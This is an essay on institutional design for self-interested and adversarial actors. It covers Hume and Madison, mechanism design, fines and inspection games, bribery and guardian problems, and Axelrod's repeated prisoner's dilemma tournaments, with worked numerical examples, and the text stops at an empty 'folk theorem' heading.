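# Can institutions make self-interested or adversarial actors behave well?

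## The question and the terms it needs

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume repeated a maxim, which he credited to earlier political writers, that anyone who designs a government should assume everyone in it is a knave who acts only from private interest. According to the maxim, if the public's only safeguard is the good will of its rulers, it has "no security at all", and the designer must therefore arrange offices and powers so that even greedy and ambitious people serve the public. This advice, the knave principle, raises the question of how far monitoring, sanctions and rewards can replace trustworthy people. Economists ask this about firms, political scientists about fisheries and arms treaties, and regulators now ask it about the companies that build and deploy powerful AI.

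Hume did not think that most people are knaves, and he found it "somewhat strange" that a maxim should be true in politics and false in fact. He gave two reasons why this happens. First, people care about their honour, but a man who cheats on behalf of his party keeps its approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else. Second, an assembly decides by majority, so once self-interest sways more than half of the members, the whole body acts as if it had no honest member. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One*, explain the point about honour in economic terms. All members share a party's good name, so in a party of 100, a member who cheats bears about a hundredth of the damage to it and keeps all of his gain.

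Hume's test case was the House of Commons, which controlled the money and could have stripped the Crown of its powers one at a time. Hume argued that it held back because the Crown had many offices to give away, and enough members preferred an office for themselves to more power for the House. Farrant and Paganelli conclude that Hume relied on knavery alone, even at the level of the constitution. That is hard to reconcile with Hume's own statement that the Crown prevails "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", which means that self-interest was not enough without some honest votes.

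The American founders knew the maxim, and Alexander Hamilton took it from Hume's essay. James Madison applied the idea to the design of a government in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed United States Constitution. Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the internal evidence points to Madison. It argues that a government must first control the governed and then control itself. Elections were the main control, but Madison also wanted "auxiliary precautions." Each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and none should depend on another for its pay, since a judge whose salary the legislature can cut is independent only in name. Each officeholder also needs legal powers to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Because the legislature is the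 strongest branch, Madison would split it into two chambers elected in different ways. He added that a large republic contains so many interests and sects that an oppressive majority is hard to assemble. All of this depends on the rivals not combining, because ambition would then have nothing to counteract it.

### Three claims under one maxim

People cite Hume and Madison for three different claims, and evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

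The boldest claim is that good institutions need no virtue from anybody. Bowles (2014), in *Nicolò Machiavelli and the Origins of Mechanism Design*, traces this hope from Machiavelli, who advised founders of republics to assume that all men are wicked, to twentieth-century economics, where well-designed incentives seemed for a time able to produce good outcomes whatever people wanted. Bowles notes that Machiavelli and Hume recommended the assumption as a precaution and did not believe it was true. He also thinks that the mathematics revealed the limits of the hope. A designer would need information that people keep to themselves, and the power to impose unlimited penalties, which a liberal society forbids and a poor offender cannot pay. Somebody must also write and enforce the rules. Farrant and Paganelli argue that even James Buchanan, the economist who revived worst-case thinking about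 government, tacitly relied on virtuous people to do this. Madison rejected the claim on 20 June 1788, in Virginia's debate over the Constitution, calling it "a chimerical idea" that any form of government could secure liberty without virtue in the people.

A more modest claim is that institutions can economise on virtue, either by getting by with less of it or by needing it in fewer places. This was Madison's considered view. In the Virginia speech he said that the voters needed virtue, which they would use to choose their rulers. In *Federalist 55* he wrote that republican government presupposes good qualities in people to a higher degree than any other form. Brennan and Hamlin's *Economising on virtue* takes its epigraph from *Federalist 57*, where Madison says that the first task is to find wise and virtuous rulers and the next is to take precautions to keep them virtuous.

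Designing rules for knaves can make sense even if most people are not knaves, because it guards against the worse of two possible mistakes. Farrant and Paganelli compare them. Rules built for knaves do little harm among angels, where they are either superfluous or somewhat inefficient. Rules built for angels give the best result of all if everyone is an angel, but a very bad one if everyone is a knave.

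The comparison assumes that rules do not change people's motives. *Economizing on virtue* (Brennan and Hamlin, 1995) examines the widespread fear that institutions designed to rely less on virtue end up undermining it. Experimenters have since looked for this effect, called crowding out, in which a fine or a control weakens a person's own willingness to behave well. If crowding out is common, using rules as insurance against bad behaviour has a drawback that the comparison left out.

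Theorists also disagree about which motives to assume when designing institutions. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, defended using *Homo economicus*, the purely self-interested chooser of economic theory, to compare constitutions. Elsewhere they argued that the right model for choosing institutions may differ from the right model for predicting behaviour inside them. Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, largely rejects this. He argues that institutions have to be incentive compatible, meaning that people will do as the design intends. What people do depends on their motives, so a designer who assumes the wrong motives will forecast the wrong behaviour. Kornhauser adds that Brennan later moved towards this position.

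The last claim is that institutions can work against people who are trying to defeat them. Nothing said so far supports it, because a designer may face worse people than Hume's knave. The knave is a self-interested actor, who breaks a rule when he gains by it and otherwise keeps it. An adversarial actor works to defeat the rule, its monitors or its tests. The two may have the same motive, since a firm can deceive its inspectors purely for money, but they respond differently to the same remedy. A larger fine may persuade the self-interested firm to comply, while the adversarial one may put more effort into the deception.

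Computer scientists have drawn this line with unusual precision. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, built a service in which people store backups on one another's machines, with no central operator. They sorted the participants into three classes:

- Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when cheating would pay.
- Rational participants deviate if, and only if, deviating brings them a net gain.
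- Byzantine participants may deviate in any way and for any reason, including a broken machine or a taste for harm.

The service's guarantees hold even if every non-Byzantine participant is self-interested, so it bears out the no-virtue claim on a small scale. At most (*n* − 2)/3 of its *n* members may be Byzantine, which allows 9 in a group of 30 co-workers and 166 in a dormitory of 500 students. A trusted authority must also control who joins, so the service still depends on some virtue in admitting members. Self-interested members who collude count as Byzantine, and such collusion is also the weak point of Madison's plan.

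"Behaving well" is also ambiguous. It can mean keeping a rule or achieving the result the rule was meant to produce. Aiyer and colleagues describe a protocol in which a machine should normally pass on a request but may send a timeout notice instead. A selfish machine can send the notice and hold up everyone's work without leaving proof of wrongdoing. Their remedy was to make the two messages equally burdensome to send, so that a machine gains nothing by sending the wrong one. Violations are usually easier to count than results, but a study that counts only violations can make an institution look more effective than it is.

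### Two herders and a meadow

Much of the theory and many of the experiments start from situations in which each person's interest conflicts with the group's. *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, presents one such situation as a game between two herders who share a meadow. The meadow can feed *L* animals well for a season, and the herders cooperate when each grazes *L*/2 animals.

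As an invented example, suppose *L* is 20 and each herder grazes either 10 or 20 animals. With 20 animals on the meadow in total, each animal earns its owner 10 at the end of the season. With 30, the grass runs short and each earns 6. With 40, each earns 4. The table gives the first herder's earnings, then the second's.

| | Second herder grazes 10 | Second herder grazes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder grazes 10** | 100, 100 | 60, 120 |
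| **First herder grazes 20** | 120, 60 | 80, 80 |

The first herder earns 20 more by overgrazing, whatever the second does (120 instead of 100, or 80 instead of 60). The same is true for the second, so both overgraze and earn 80 each, when they could have earned 100 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The bottom right-hand cell, where both overgraze, is its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. This example shows that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

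The meadow is a common-pool resource because it is hard to fence off and each animal leaves less grass for the others. Suppose the herders could hire a watchman to fine anyone who grazes more than 10. If he keeps both to the limit, their joint earnings rise from 160 to 200, which more than covers a wage of 30. But his work is a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. A herder who paid his whole wage would spend 30 to gain 20, and each would like the other to pay. Taking a shared benefit without contributing to it is free riding. When people free ride on monitoring and punishment, economists call it second-order free riding, and it can leave a good rule unenforced even though everybody wants it.

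Suppose the watchman catches an overgrazer with probability *p* and fines him *F*. A self-interested herder who cares only about his average earnings keeps to the limit when *p* × *F* is more than 20, the gain from overgrazing. If the chance of being caught is one in two, any fine above 40 is enough. If it is one in ten, the fine must exceed 200, but a cheat can have earned at most 120 from the season, so Bowles's point about offenders who cannot pay applies even with only two herders.

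All of this treats *p* as fixed, and an adversarial herder does not. He moves the extra animals at night, or splits the profit with the watchman, and *p* falls towards zero while the official fine stays where it was. (Who makes the watchman do his job is the guardian problem, and it is older than any of this mathematics.)

Researchers in three traditions look for ways out of the bottom right-hand cell. In mechanism design, economists such as Leonid Hurwicz work backwards from a desired result to rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Theorists of reciprocity study when people who expect to meet again keep their bargains because each can respond to a breach by breaching in turn. Ostrom and her colleagues studied communities that manage their own forests, fisheries and irrigation canals to find out what the lasting arrangements had in common.

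### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem about the meadow depends on the payoff table it starts from. Theory is strongest when it rules things out, for example by showing that a fine of 30 will fail when the watchman catches one cheat in two. But it cannot establish that real herders face these payoffs or care about nothing else. Simulation has much the same weakness. A researcher specifies how artificial herders decide and runs thousands of seasons, often for cases too complex to solve with algebra, but the outcome still depends on the chosen decision rules. When AI systems play the herders, their choices are real observations, but only of those systems under those instructions.

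Laboratory experimenters set the payoffs themselves and decide at random which groups get a monitor, so they can say with some confidence what the monitor caused. But the setting is artificial. The players are often students, the stakes are small, a session may last only an hour or two, and players cannot bribe the experimenter. Randomised field trials keep the random assignment but take place in real villages and workplaces, where cheats have real money to lose. Each trial tests one programme in one place, and may end before cheats have learned the new system. Some institutions cannot be tested this way at all, because researchers cannot randomly choose, for example, which nuclear powers will face inspectors.

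Tests of any kind have a further limit when adversaries are involved. Aiyer and colleagues warned that it is not enough for a protocol to withstand the attacks its creator listed, because participants can invent others. They wanted proof instead, but a proof covers only the adversary that its assumptions describe.

Field comparisons of shared resources involve real stakes and very long periods, sometimes generations, but they offer no clean way to tell cause from effect. Villages with watchmen may have healthier meadows because of the watchmen, or they may be able to afford watchmen because their meadows are healthy. Communities whose arrangements collapsed early may also have left little to study.

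For rare events with high stakes, such as a state cheating on an arms treaty, past cases are often the only evidence. They are especially valuable because some of the people involved did everything they could to defeat the rules. But there is no control group, and any two cases differ in many ways. A more serious problem is that the record contains only the breaches that somebody discovered, so a clean record may mean either that the rule worked or that the cheating went undetected.

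## Theory of rules that make honesty pay

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) defines a mechanism as the actions open to each participant, together with an outcome function that assigns a physical result to every combination of actions. The definition excludes people's opinions of the results. For example, an electoral law determines who takes office, but no legislature can dictate how each citizen feels about the winner. The designer therefore needs rules that work with whatever preferences people have. In an incentive-compatible mechanism, honest or intended behaviour is also each participant's best choice.

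### Honest bids and honest votes

The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everybody submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to one bidder. The table shows her gain from an honest bid, a low one and a high one.

| Best rival bid | She bids 100 | She bids 70 | She bids 130 |
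|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 (loses the auction) | 20 |
| 120 | 0 (loses the auction) | 0 (loses the auction) | −20 |

A false bid never does better than an honest bid of 100 and sometimes does worse, because her own bid determines only whether she wins, while a rival's bid sets the price. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays her own bid, honesty would earn her nothing, so she would bid below her true value by an amount that depends on her guess about the others. In this auction she needs no such guess, whether the others are honest, greedy or confused.

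Collusion between bidders does matter. If her only serious rival values the painting at 80 but agrees to bid 5, the two can share a saving of 75. The auctioneer can also cheat by opening the envelopes, seeing bids of 100 and 80, and announcing an invented bid of 99. The table covers neither case because it applies only when bidders act alone and the auctioneer follows the rules.

Making honesty pay is harder with public goods. Under a proposal named after Erik Lindahl, people would pay for a public good according to how much they say they want it. Hurwicz recounts Paul Samuelson's objection from the 1950s that if everyone else answers truthfully, you gain by understating your interest. Samuelson suspected that any decentralised scheme would have the same problem.

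In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found schemes in which nobody gains by lying on their own. Suppose three villagers are considering a well that costs 90, or 30 each. It is worth 50 to Ada, 44 to Ben and 5 to Carl, so after paying their shares Ada would be 20 better off, Ben 14 better off and Carl 25 worse off. Together they would gain 9, so the village should build. Under Clarke's rule, anyone whose report changes the decision also pays a tax equal to the other two's combined loss from the change. Without Ada's report the village would not build, because Ben and Carl together would lose 11, so she pays 11. Ben pays 5 by the same reasoning. Carl's report changes nothing, so he pays no tax. He could block the well by claiming a loss of 40, but he would then owe 34, the amount Ada and Ben would lose, to save himself 25.

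The taxes bring in 16, and this money has to leave the village. If the village shared it out equally, Carl would have a reason to claim a loss of 33 instead of 25. The village would still build the well, but Ada's tax would rise to 19 and Ben's to 13, and Carl's third of the proceeds would double from about 5 to about 11. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no scheme can always choose the efficient project, always balance its budget and also make honesty each person's best policy whatever the others do. This scheme is also open to collusion. If Ada and Ben each claim a gain of 60, neither report alone changes the decision, so neither of them pays a tax.

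Groves and John Ledyard achieved more in 1977 by accepting a weaker guarantee than the bidder had. As Hurwicz describes their mechanism, each participant names a number and need not reveal what they want, and with three or more people the result is an efficient Nash equilibrium. Each person therefore does best only if the others also play their equilibrium strategies.

Bowles describes a pay scheme for teams that has a similar flaw. When nobody can verify individual effort, each member receives the full value of the team's output minus a constant. Suppose ten workers produce 1,000 and the constant is 900, so each earns 100. If one slacks and output drops by 50, his pay drops by 50, so he bears the full loss he causes. But everyone else's pay drops by 50 too. The wage bill falls by 500 while output falls by only 50, so whoever keeps the 450 difference has good reason to pay a worker to slack.

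### Fines, and violators who cannot pay them

Most rule-makers use a blunter method, which is to forbid something and punish the people they catch. The economist Gary Becker developed the modern theory of this approach in his essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). He assumed that a person offends when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Someone who cares only about the average result therefore faces the same condition as the herder in the meadow. He complies if the chance of capture times the penalty at least equals his gain, or *p* × *F* ≥ *g*. With a gain of 100 and a one-in-five chance of capture, the penalty must be at least 500.

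A penalty of 1,000 and one chance in ten would deter him equally well and need fewer police. Becker pointed out that, for such offenders, the cheapest policy is to push *p* towards zero and raise *F* to match. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so severely and caught so few offenders. He did not recommend this policy for offenders who enjoy risk, because a rise in the chance of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage rise in the punishment. The estimates he cited for seven serious crimes in the United States generally fitted that pattern. He wanted to minimise the sum of the harm from crime, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, which means that some offences are not worth preventing.

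Large but rarely imposed fines also run into the limit Bowles noted, that offenders may be unable to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed this limit in accident law. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. The same applies to fines. If the violator in the example can pay only 300, the fine of 500 is in effect a fine of 300, and his expected penalty is 60 against a gain of 100. Raising the fine to 5,000 would not change this. To deter him, the authorities would have to catch him one time in three, and if his gain exceeded what they could collect, even certain capture would not deter him.

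Large firms can be in the same position. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Legislators can keep fines from being trivial to rich firms by scaling them to company size, as the EU's AI Act does with caps based on turnover. This does not help when the possible harm is many times larger than the firm's assets.

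Shavell went through the remedies, and each has a catch:

- **Compulsory insurance** works well if the insurer can observe how careful the client is and price the policy accordingly. If it can't, a fully insured client in Shavell's model takes no care at all.
- **A minimum level of assets** shuts out too many people. A chemical plant might cause losses of up to several million dollars while its expected losses are only $100,000, and a $2 million requirement would exclude operators who would gladly have paid the $100,000.
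- **Liability for others**, such as a parent company, helps if they have money of their own at stake and can control what the injurer does.
- **Direct safety rules** are only as good as the regulator's knowledge.
- **Prison** can deter people whose assets are not enough to make them careful, but it is expensive.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, Shavell (2005) returned to two of these remedies and again found that insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot see what their clients do. All these findings concern accidents. Insurance looks even worse for deliberate violations, since fines would do little to deter a firm that could insure against them.

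A violator can also spend money to reduce *p*. Suppose he can falsify his records for 60 and cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.05. With a fine of 500, an open violation brings no profit on average, but a hidden one earns 100 − 60 − 25 = 15. The fine now has to be at least 800 to remove this profit. A higher fine also increases the amount he saves with each further reduction in *p*.

### When the inspector also makes choices

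So far *p* has been a number that the authorities set, but in practice it depends on inspectors, who have their own incentives. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasted two decisions. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella needs to know only the probability of rain. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who are themselves deciding whether to patrol. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the police's decision as a given probability, like the chance of rain.

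His alternative is the inspection game. A violator still gains 100 and faces a fine of 500, while an inspection takes effort that the inspector values at 10 and earns him a reward of 40 if it uncovers a violation. If more than a quarter of people violate, inspectors gain by inspecting everybody, which makes violating a losing choice, so people stop. Inspectors then find nothing and stop inspecting, and violating becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium combines a violation rate of 10/40, or 25 per cent, which leaves inspectors indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, with an inspection rate of 100/500, or 20 per cent, which leaves people indifferent between violating and complying.

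Doubling the fine to 1,000 cuts the inspection rate to 10 per cent but leaves the violation rate at 25 per cent, because the fine does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. Tsebelis stated this conclusion in the title of a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). The way to reduce violations in this game is to change the inspector's incentives, by making inspections cheaper or increasing the reward for discovering a violation. If an inspection cost 5 instead of 10, the violation rate would halve.

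The most important objection is that Tsebelis's result fails if the policy-maker acts before the potential offenders do, which *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) showed. An authority that could commit itself to inspecting 21 per cent of firms would make the expected fine 105 and stop the violations. If it doubled the fine, it would need only about half as many inspections, as Becker thought. But these inspections would find no violations, so inspectors would bear the cost of each one without ever collecting a reward, and somebody would have to make them continue. Tsebelis's result is best read as a warning about authorities that cannot keep such a commitment. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add that even when both sides choose at the same time, the result holds only for a limited range of policies and fairly small changes in payoffs. For example,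 a fine below 100 would leave everybody violating even if inspection were certain. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

People in a laboratory did not behave as the equilibrium predicts either. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people in Leipzig play a version with real theft. Participants first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, half of them could steal from someone, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10, and the others could pay 5 to inspect and earn 10 for catching a thief. The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest, with the order reversed in a second experiment. The theory predicted that the higher fine would leave theft at 50 per cent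 and cut inspection from 83 to 20 per cent. Instead, it reduced both, and inspection fell by less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully rational. However, participants had only 15 rounds at each fine, whereas professional cheats and inspectors have years to adjust to each other.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, assumed that citizens and inspectors copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating carefully. In very large populations, crime and inspection cycle endlessly, but in small ones chance eventually wipes out one of the behaviours. High fines then make crime likely to disappear. Surprisingly, so do fines barely above the gain from crime, while medium fines work least well. When inspectors are very scarce, the size of the fine stops mattering,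 and crime that starts out rare ends up taking over. This is probably because inspecting isn't worthwhile while crime is rare, so the few inspectors all give it up, leaving nobody to copy. Real inspectorates can hire new inspectors, but the model still gives some reason to worry about those that shrink because there is little for them to find.

An authority may not know how hard its inspectors are working. Suppose an inspector responsible for 100 firms reports two violations. He may have checked 50 firms, of which 4 per cent were cheating, or five firms, of which 40 per cent were. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only the number of detected offenders. When several levels of effort would produce the same number, the authority can get only the lowest of them. Harsher punishment can reduce deterrence because it lowers the maximum effort the authority can obtain. This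 reverses if the inspector himself strongly wants to curb crime, in which case only high levels of effort are possible.

### Bonuses and bribes

Paying inspectors for results can lead them to neglect work that is hard to measure, a problem that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in 1991 in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Most jobs include some tasks that are easy to measure and some that aren't. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a strong reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Their example was teachers whose pay depends on test scores and who neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

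A bonus for each finding can draw an inspector away from serious faults. Suppose he earns 20 per finding and can find either ten paperwork faults or one hidden leak in a day. Paperwork earns him 200 and the leak earns 20. If he follows the bonus, his record will look excellent and the leaks will continue. The authority could pay more for leaks, but only if it knew how many there were to find. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract may be a flat wage with no bonus, and that it can help to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Under a flat wage, however, the inspector will look for leaks only if he doesn't mind the work or cares whether the plant leaks.

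The inspector may also take a bribe from the violator. Jean Tirole modelled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), where an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker, and the worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. In the running example, the violator will pay up to 500 to avoid a fine of 500, while the inspector earns only 40 for reporting him. Any bribe between those figures leaves both of them better off. To prevent it, the authority must make a report worth at least 500 to the inspector. Doubling the fine doubles that sum, so Becker's cheap combination of rare inspections and enormous fines also raises the cost of keeping each inspector honest.

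Giving the inspector the whole fine would close the gap, but it would also tempt the inspector to accuse the innocent. Tirole's model leaves out this danger because its supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. In some industries, the firm under audit chooses and pays its own auditor. Researchers later tested this practice in a trial in Gujarat, India.

Punishing the wrong party for a bribe can backfire. *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) models a briber, an official who may or may not deliver the favour, and an inspector. A heavier penalty on officials who deliver reduces the number of completed deals, but a heavier penalty on bribers leads to fewer bribes and more completed deals. The inspection rate has to keep the official indifferent between delivering and not delivering, so it doesn't change when the penalty on bribers rises. Bribers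 who face a larger penalty at the same risk keep bribing only if officials deliver more often, which they do in equilibrium. This effect arises in one particular equilibrium, in which all three players randomise. Spengler also assumes that nobody can bribe the inspector, which is the assumption Tirole's model was built to remove.

### Who guards the guardians

Hurwicz discussed this difficulty in its general form in his lecture. He began with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because nobody could trust the guards. Plato was more optimistic about guardians, and in his *Republic* Glaucon finds it absurd that one should need a guard.

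Hurwicz argued that even a good mechanism needs enforcement. Some economists would say that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself, because by definition nobody gains by departing from it alone. But the definition compares only the moves that the mechanism allows. A bidder in the second-price auction cannot improve on an honest bid by naming another figure, but she might improve on it by bribing the auctioneer. Hurwicz used the term "true game" for the game that includes every move people can actually make, including illegal ones, and the consequences of those moves. The designer wants people to play the legal game within it.

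In this framework, enforcement succeeds when the consequences in the true game make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. A strict version would require that for each illegal move, every player has a legal one that serves him better whatever the others do. Hurwicz considered that too demanding, since a person who normally obeys the law may lose by obeying it when everyone around him cheats. He also separated enforcement from the wider job of implementation. A pension law, for example, needs officials to check entitlements, collect contributions and send payments. If they fail, the outcome in the statute will not occur even if no pensioner lies.

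People must do all this work, and they are also players in the true game. If the inspectors need inspectors, so do those inspectors, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Hurwicz mentioned some devices that need no guardian, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. For everything else, he offered three main ways to stop the regress.

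**Voters.** If the police are corrupt and their supervisors hold elected office, citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to control the police. Oversight then runs in a circle, because the police oversee citizens, citizens oversee the supervisors, and the supervisors oversee the police. Hurwicz assumed free elections and an aroused public. But each voter can free ride on other people's efforts to find out which officials are corrupt. Voters may also dislike the rule itself, as with Prohibition, Hurwicz's example of a law that no one could implement.

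**A circle of guards.** Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three people are enough for every guard to be watched. Hurwicz said that the circle succeeds if watching someone makes him behave truthfully, which is a strong assumption. Being honest is in each guard's interest if he expects the others to report him. But if the guards agree to split the treasure, they all gain by staying silent, and there is no one outside the circle to report to.

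Hurwicz described a case in which self-interest did break such an agreement. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Senior judicial officials then organised a sting, and the corrupt members faced arrest and prosecution. The officials were not elected, but the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. This is a good example of an institution that works on ambition alone, at least at the level of these officials. It still depends on whoever controls promotions, because exposing corruption advances a career only if they want it exposed.

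Hurwicz used the word **intervenors** for people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. He thought them rare "but not non-existent", and said that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. His evidence, which he called casual empiricism, was that many rules work tolerably well and that some judges visibly try to apply the constitution as they understand it.

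Relying on intervenors means relying on some people's virtue, as Hurwicz openly acknowledged. In his formal terms, an intervenor's preferences must rule out acting illegally himself, and a mechanism takes preferences as given. The designer can therefore give an intervenor powers but cannot create one by rewriting the rules. Hurwicz insisted that self-interest can sometimes make enforcement work without intervenors, and the voters and the sting support that limited claim. But he claimed only that enforcement is "not always impossible", which is much weaker than saying that good institutions need no virtue from anybody.

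The amount of virtue required may be small. Suppose guard 1 is incorruptible and the other two guards in the circle are knaves who know this. Guard 1 will report guard 3 for covering up, so guard 3 will report guard 2 if he covers up, and guard 2 has to do his job as well. One honest guard is enough to make the whole circle work, which is the economy in virtue that Madison hoped for. This holds only while guard 1 keeps his post and can see what guard 3 is doing. An adversarial colleague, unlike a merely self-interested one, will try to have guard 1 removed or to hide guard 3's actions from him.

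## Theory of retaliation between repeated partners

Two parties who expect to deal with each other again may not need an outsider, such as an auctioneer, inspector or honest guard, to protect their bargain. Each can respond to a breach by ceasing to cooperate. Game theorists study this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players face the herders' choice in every round. Each earns *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect (break the agreement). If only one defects, the defector earns *T* and the other earns *S*. Most researchers use *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

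### When the future outweighs a breach

In the harshest form of retaliation, each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Whether this threat deters defection depends on δ, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. δ reflects both the player's patience and the chance of a next round. A perfectly patient player who believes each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last has a δ of 0.9.

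Keeping the agreement earns *R* in every round, which is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ). Breaking it earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, or

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The two herders happen to have the same threshold, (120 − 100)/(120 − 80). If they are patient and see at least an even chance of another season together, they can dismiss the watchman and save his wage. More generally, Axelrod states in *How to Promote Cooperation* that cooperation based on reciprocity can last among egoists with no central authority if the "shadow of the future" is long enough.

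The players need no outside reward to carry out this threat, because once one defects forever, the other earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. But both would gain by resuming cooperation, so a cheat may expect his victim to relent after a few rounds, and then he has less to fear than the formula implies. Permanent retaliation is also absent from the real commons that researchers have studied.

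The formula also assumes that the victim notices at once. If a breach goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the cheat collects *T* in all of them before retaliation begins, and the condition becomes

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The table gives the threshold for the usual payoffs. The last column converts it into the number of rounds perfectly patient players would need to expect their relationship to last.

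| Rounds before the victim responds | Lowest δ that deters | Expected rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 18 |

A breach that nobody ever notices benefits the party that commits it at any δ. Parties with no court above them therefore still need monitors, which is one reason arms-control treaties provide for inspections. An adversarial party can change *k* by spending money on concealment, just as the dishonest herder changed his chance of being caught.

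### Axelrod's tournaments

These conditions show that cooperation can last, but not how to play against a partner whose strategy is unknown. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem with a computer tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Fourteen experts submitted programs, and each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would each score 600 points in their match.

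Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are not the first to defect. Axelrod then ran a second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants knew the earlier results but not how long each match would last, and tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand.

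The tournaments showed that even with no enforcer, a simple reciprocator called tit-for-tat could earn more than programs that experts had written to do better. Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its partner, so it cannot outscore the partner in any match. It came first because its matches produced high scores for both sides.

It is not clear that tit-for-tat is the best way to play. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the scores of the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* Two programs that were not nice largely decided the order of the top eight. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of them, while another nice program scored only 158 against one of them. The researchers then divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the finals, and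 two other nice programs won 30 and 25 per cent. When the eight nice programs played only each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

Luck also contributed to tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the surviving Fortran code to replay the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the replays. Most of the rest went to an entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways of ending a cycle of retaliation. The field suited tit-for-tat, since many entrants had designed their programs with the first tournament in mind, and on average the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the originals, at 16th. Most of the strategies above it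 had been developed through machine training. They cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

Niceness held up better in these tests than tit-for-tat did, with nice programs winning 99.7 per cent of the two-stage tournaments. But a nice player does better than a defector only if it meets enough reciprocators. Suppose matches last ten rounds on average (δ = 0.9) and everyone except a few tit-for-tat players always defects. A defector scores 10 per match against another defector. Tit-for-tat scores 9 against a defector, because it loses the first round, but 30 against another tit-for-tat player. A lone reciprocator therefore does worse than the defectors, while a small cluster does better if its members play each other in more than one in 21 of their matches.

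### The folk theorem

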